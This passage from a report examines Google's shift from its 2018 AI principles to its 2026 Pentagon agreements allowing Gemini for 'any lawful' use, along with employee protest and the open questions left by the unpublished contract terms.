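On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed decisions favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

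### Google's AI principles

In 2018, Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyze drone footage. Several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract (Fortune, 2026).

That June Google published a set of AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose goes against international law and human rights. The newsletter Memorandum (2026) calls this a pledge never to build AI for weapons or surveillance, which is a little too broad, because the principles did not rule out surveillance within accepted norms. Google also said it would keep working with the military in areas like training and recruitment, and a chatbot for office work would probably have been acceptable even then.

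In February 2025, ten months before GenAI.mil opened, Google deleted the list. In its current principles, Google commits to appropriate human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it doesn't rule out weapons or surveillance by name. The principles are a company policy that Google can rewrite, and they bind the Pentagon only if the contract includes them.

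Google still turns down some military work. After an internal ethics review, it withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, which cited Bloomberg. The company seems willing to sell the military a general-purpose model but more reluctant to build a particular weapon. The difference is real, though a customer can use a general-purpose model for many things. The Next Web suggested the distinction may be meaningless on classified networks.

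### The April 2026 agreement and the employees' letter

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement apparently gives Google no veto over how the government uses the models, according to *Google and Pentagon reportedly agree on deal for ‘any lawful’ use* (Weatherbed, 2026). If so, Google would find it hard to enforce any limits it negotiated.

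A day earlier, Google employees had sent chief executive Sundar Pichai an open letter asking him to refuse classified military work. Reported signature counts range from 560 to more than 600, probably because people were still signing. The signers included directors and vice presidents, according to Gizmodo's *Google Signs Pentagon AI Deal Despite Employee Backlash*. They warned that AI systems "do make mistakes" and gave lethal autonomous weapons and widespread surveillance as examples of misuse, according to Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*.

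*Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract. Unlike in 2018, the company did not back down. The employees' letter concerned classified work, so it is not evidence that the signers objected to Gemini on GenAI.mil.

Google also had limited bargaining power. After ChatGPT and Grok became available on the site in August, an official told Vincent that the department would keep building systems that prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one company. If Google objected to a use of Gemini, the department could now move the work to a competitor's model on the same site.

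### What the unpublished contract leaves open

Neither Google nor the department has published the agreement that covers GenAI.mil. The wording reported in April concerns classified networks, but the same or similar terms probably apply to the unclassified site. Tom's Hardware describes the classified deal as an amendment to Google's existing contract with the department, and that contract may also cover GenAI.mil. Even if GenAI.mil has a separate contract, Hegseth's order should have added the "any lawful use" clause to it by July.

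Without the contract's text, outsiders can't tell whether it has exceptions, whether Google may suspend the service over a use it considers unlawful, or whether Google must adjust the model when Gemini refuses a lawful request. They also can't tell how Google would learn of misuse, since a customer as large as the Pentagon is probably exempt from the company's usual abuse monitoring.

For example, an analyst might ask Gemini to compile profiles of Americans who protested outside a base, using only their public posts. The network would probably allow it. The request might well be illegal, depending on the analyst's job and reason for asking, because law and military rules restrict the collection of information about Americans. If the department's lawyers approved it, any right Google had to object would have to come from the contract.
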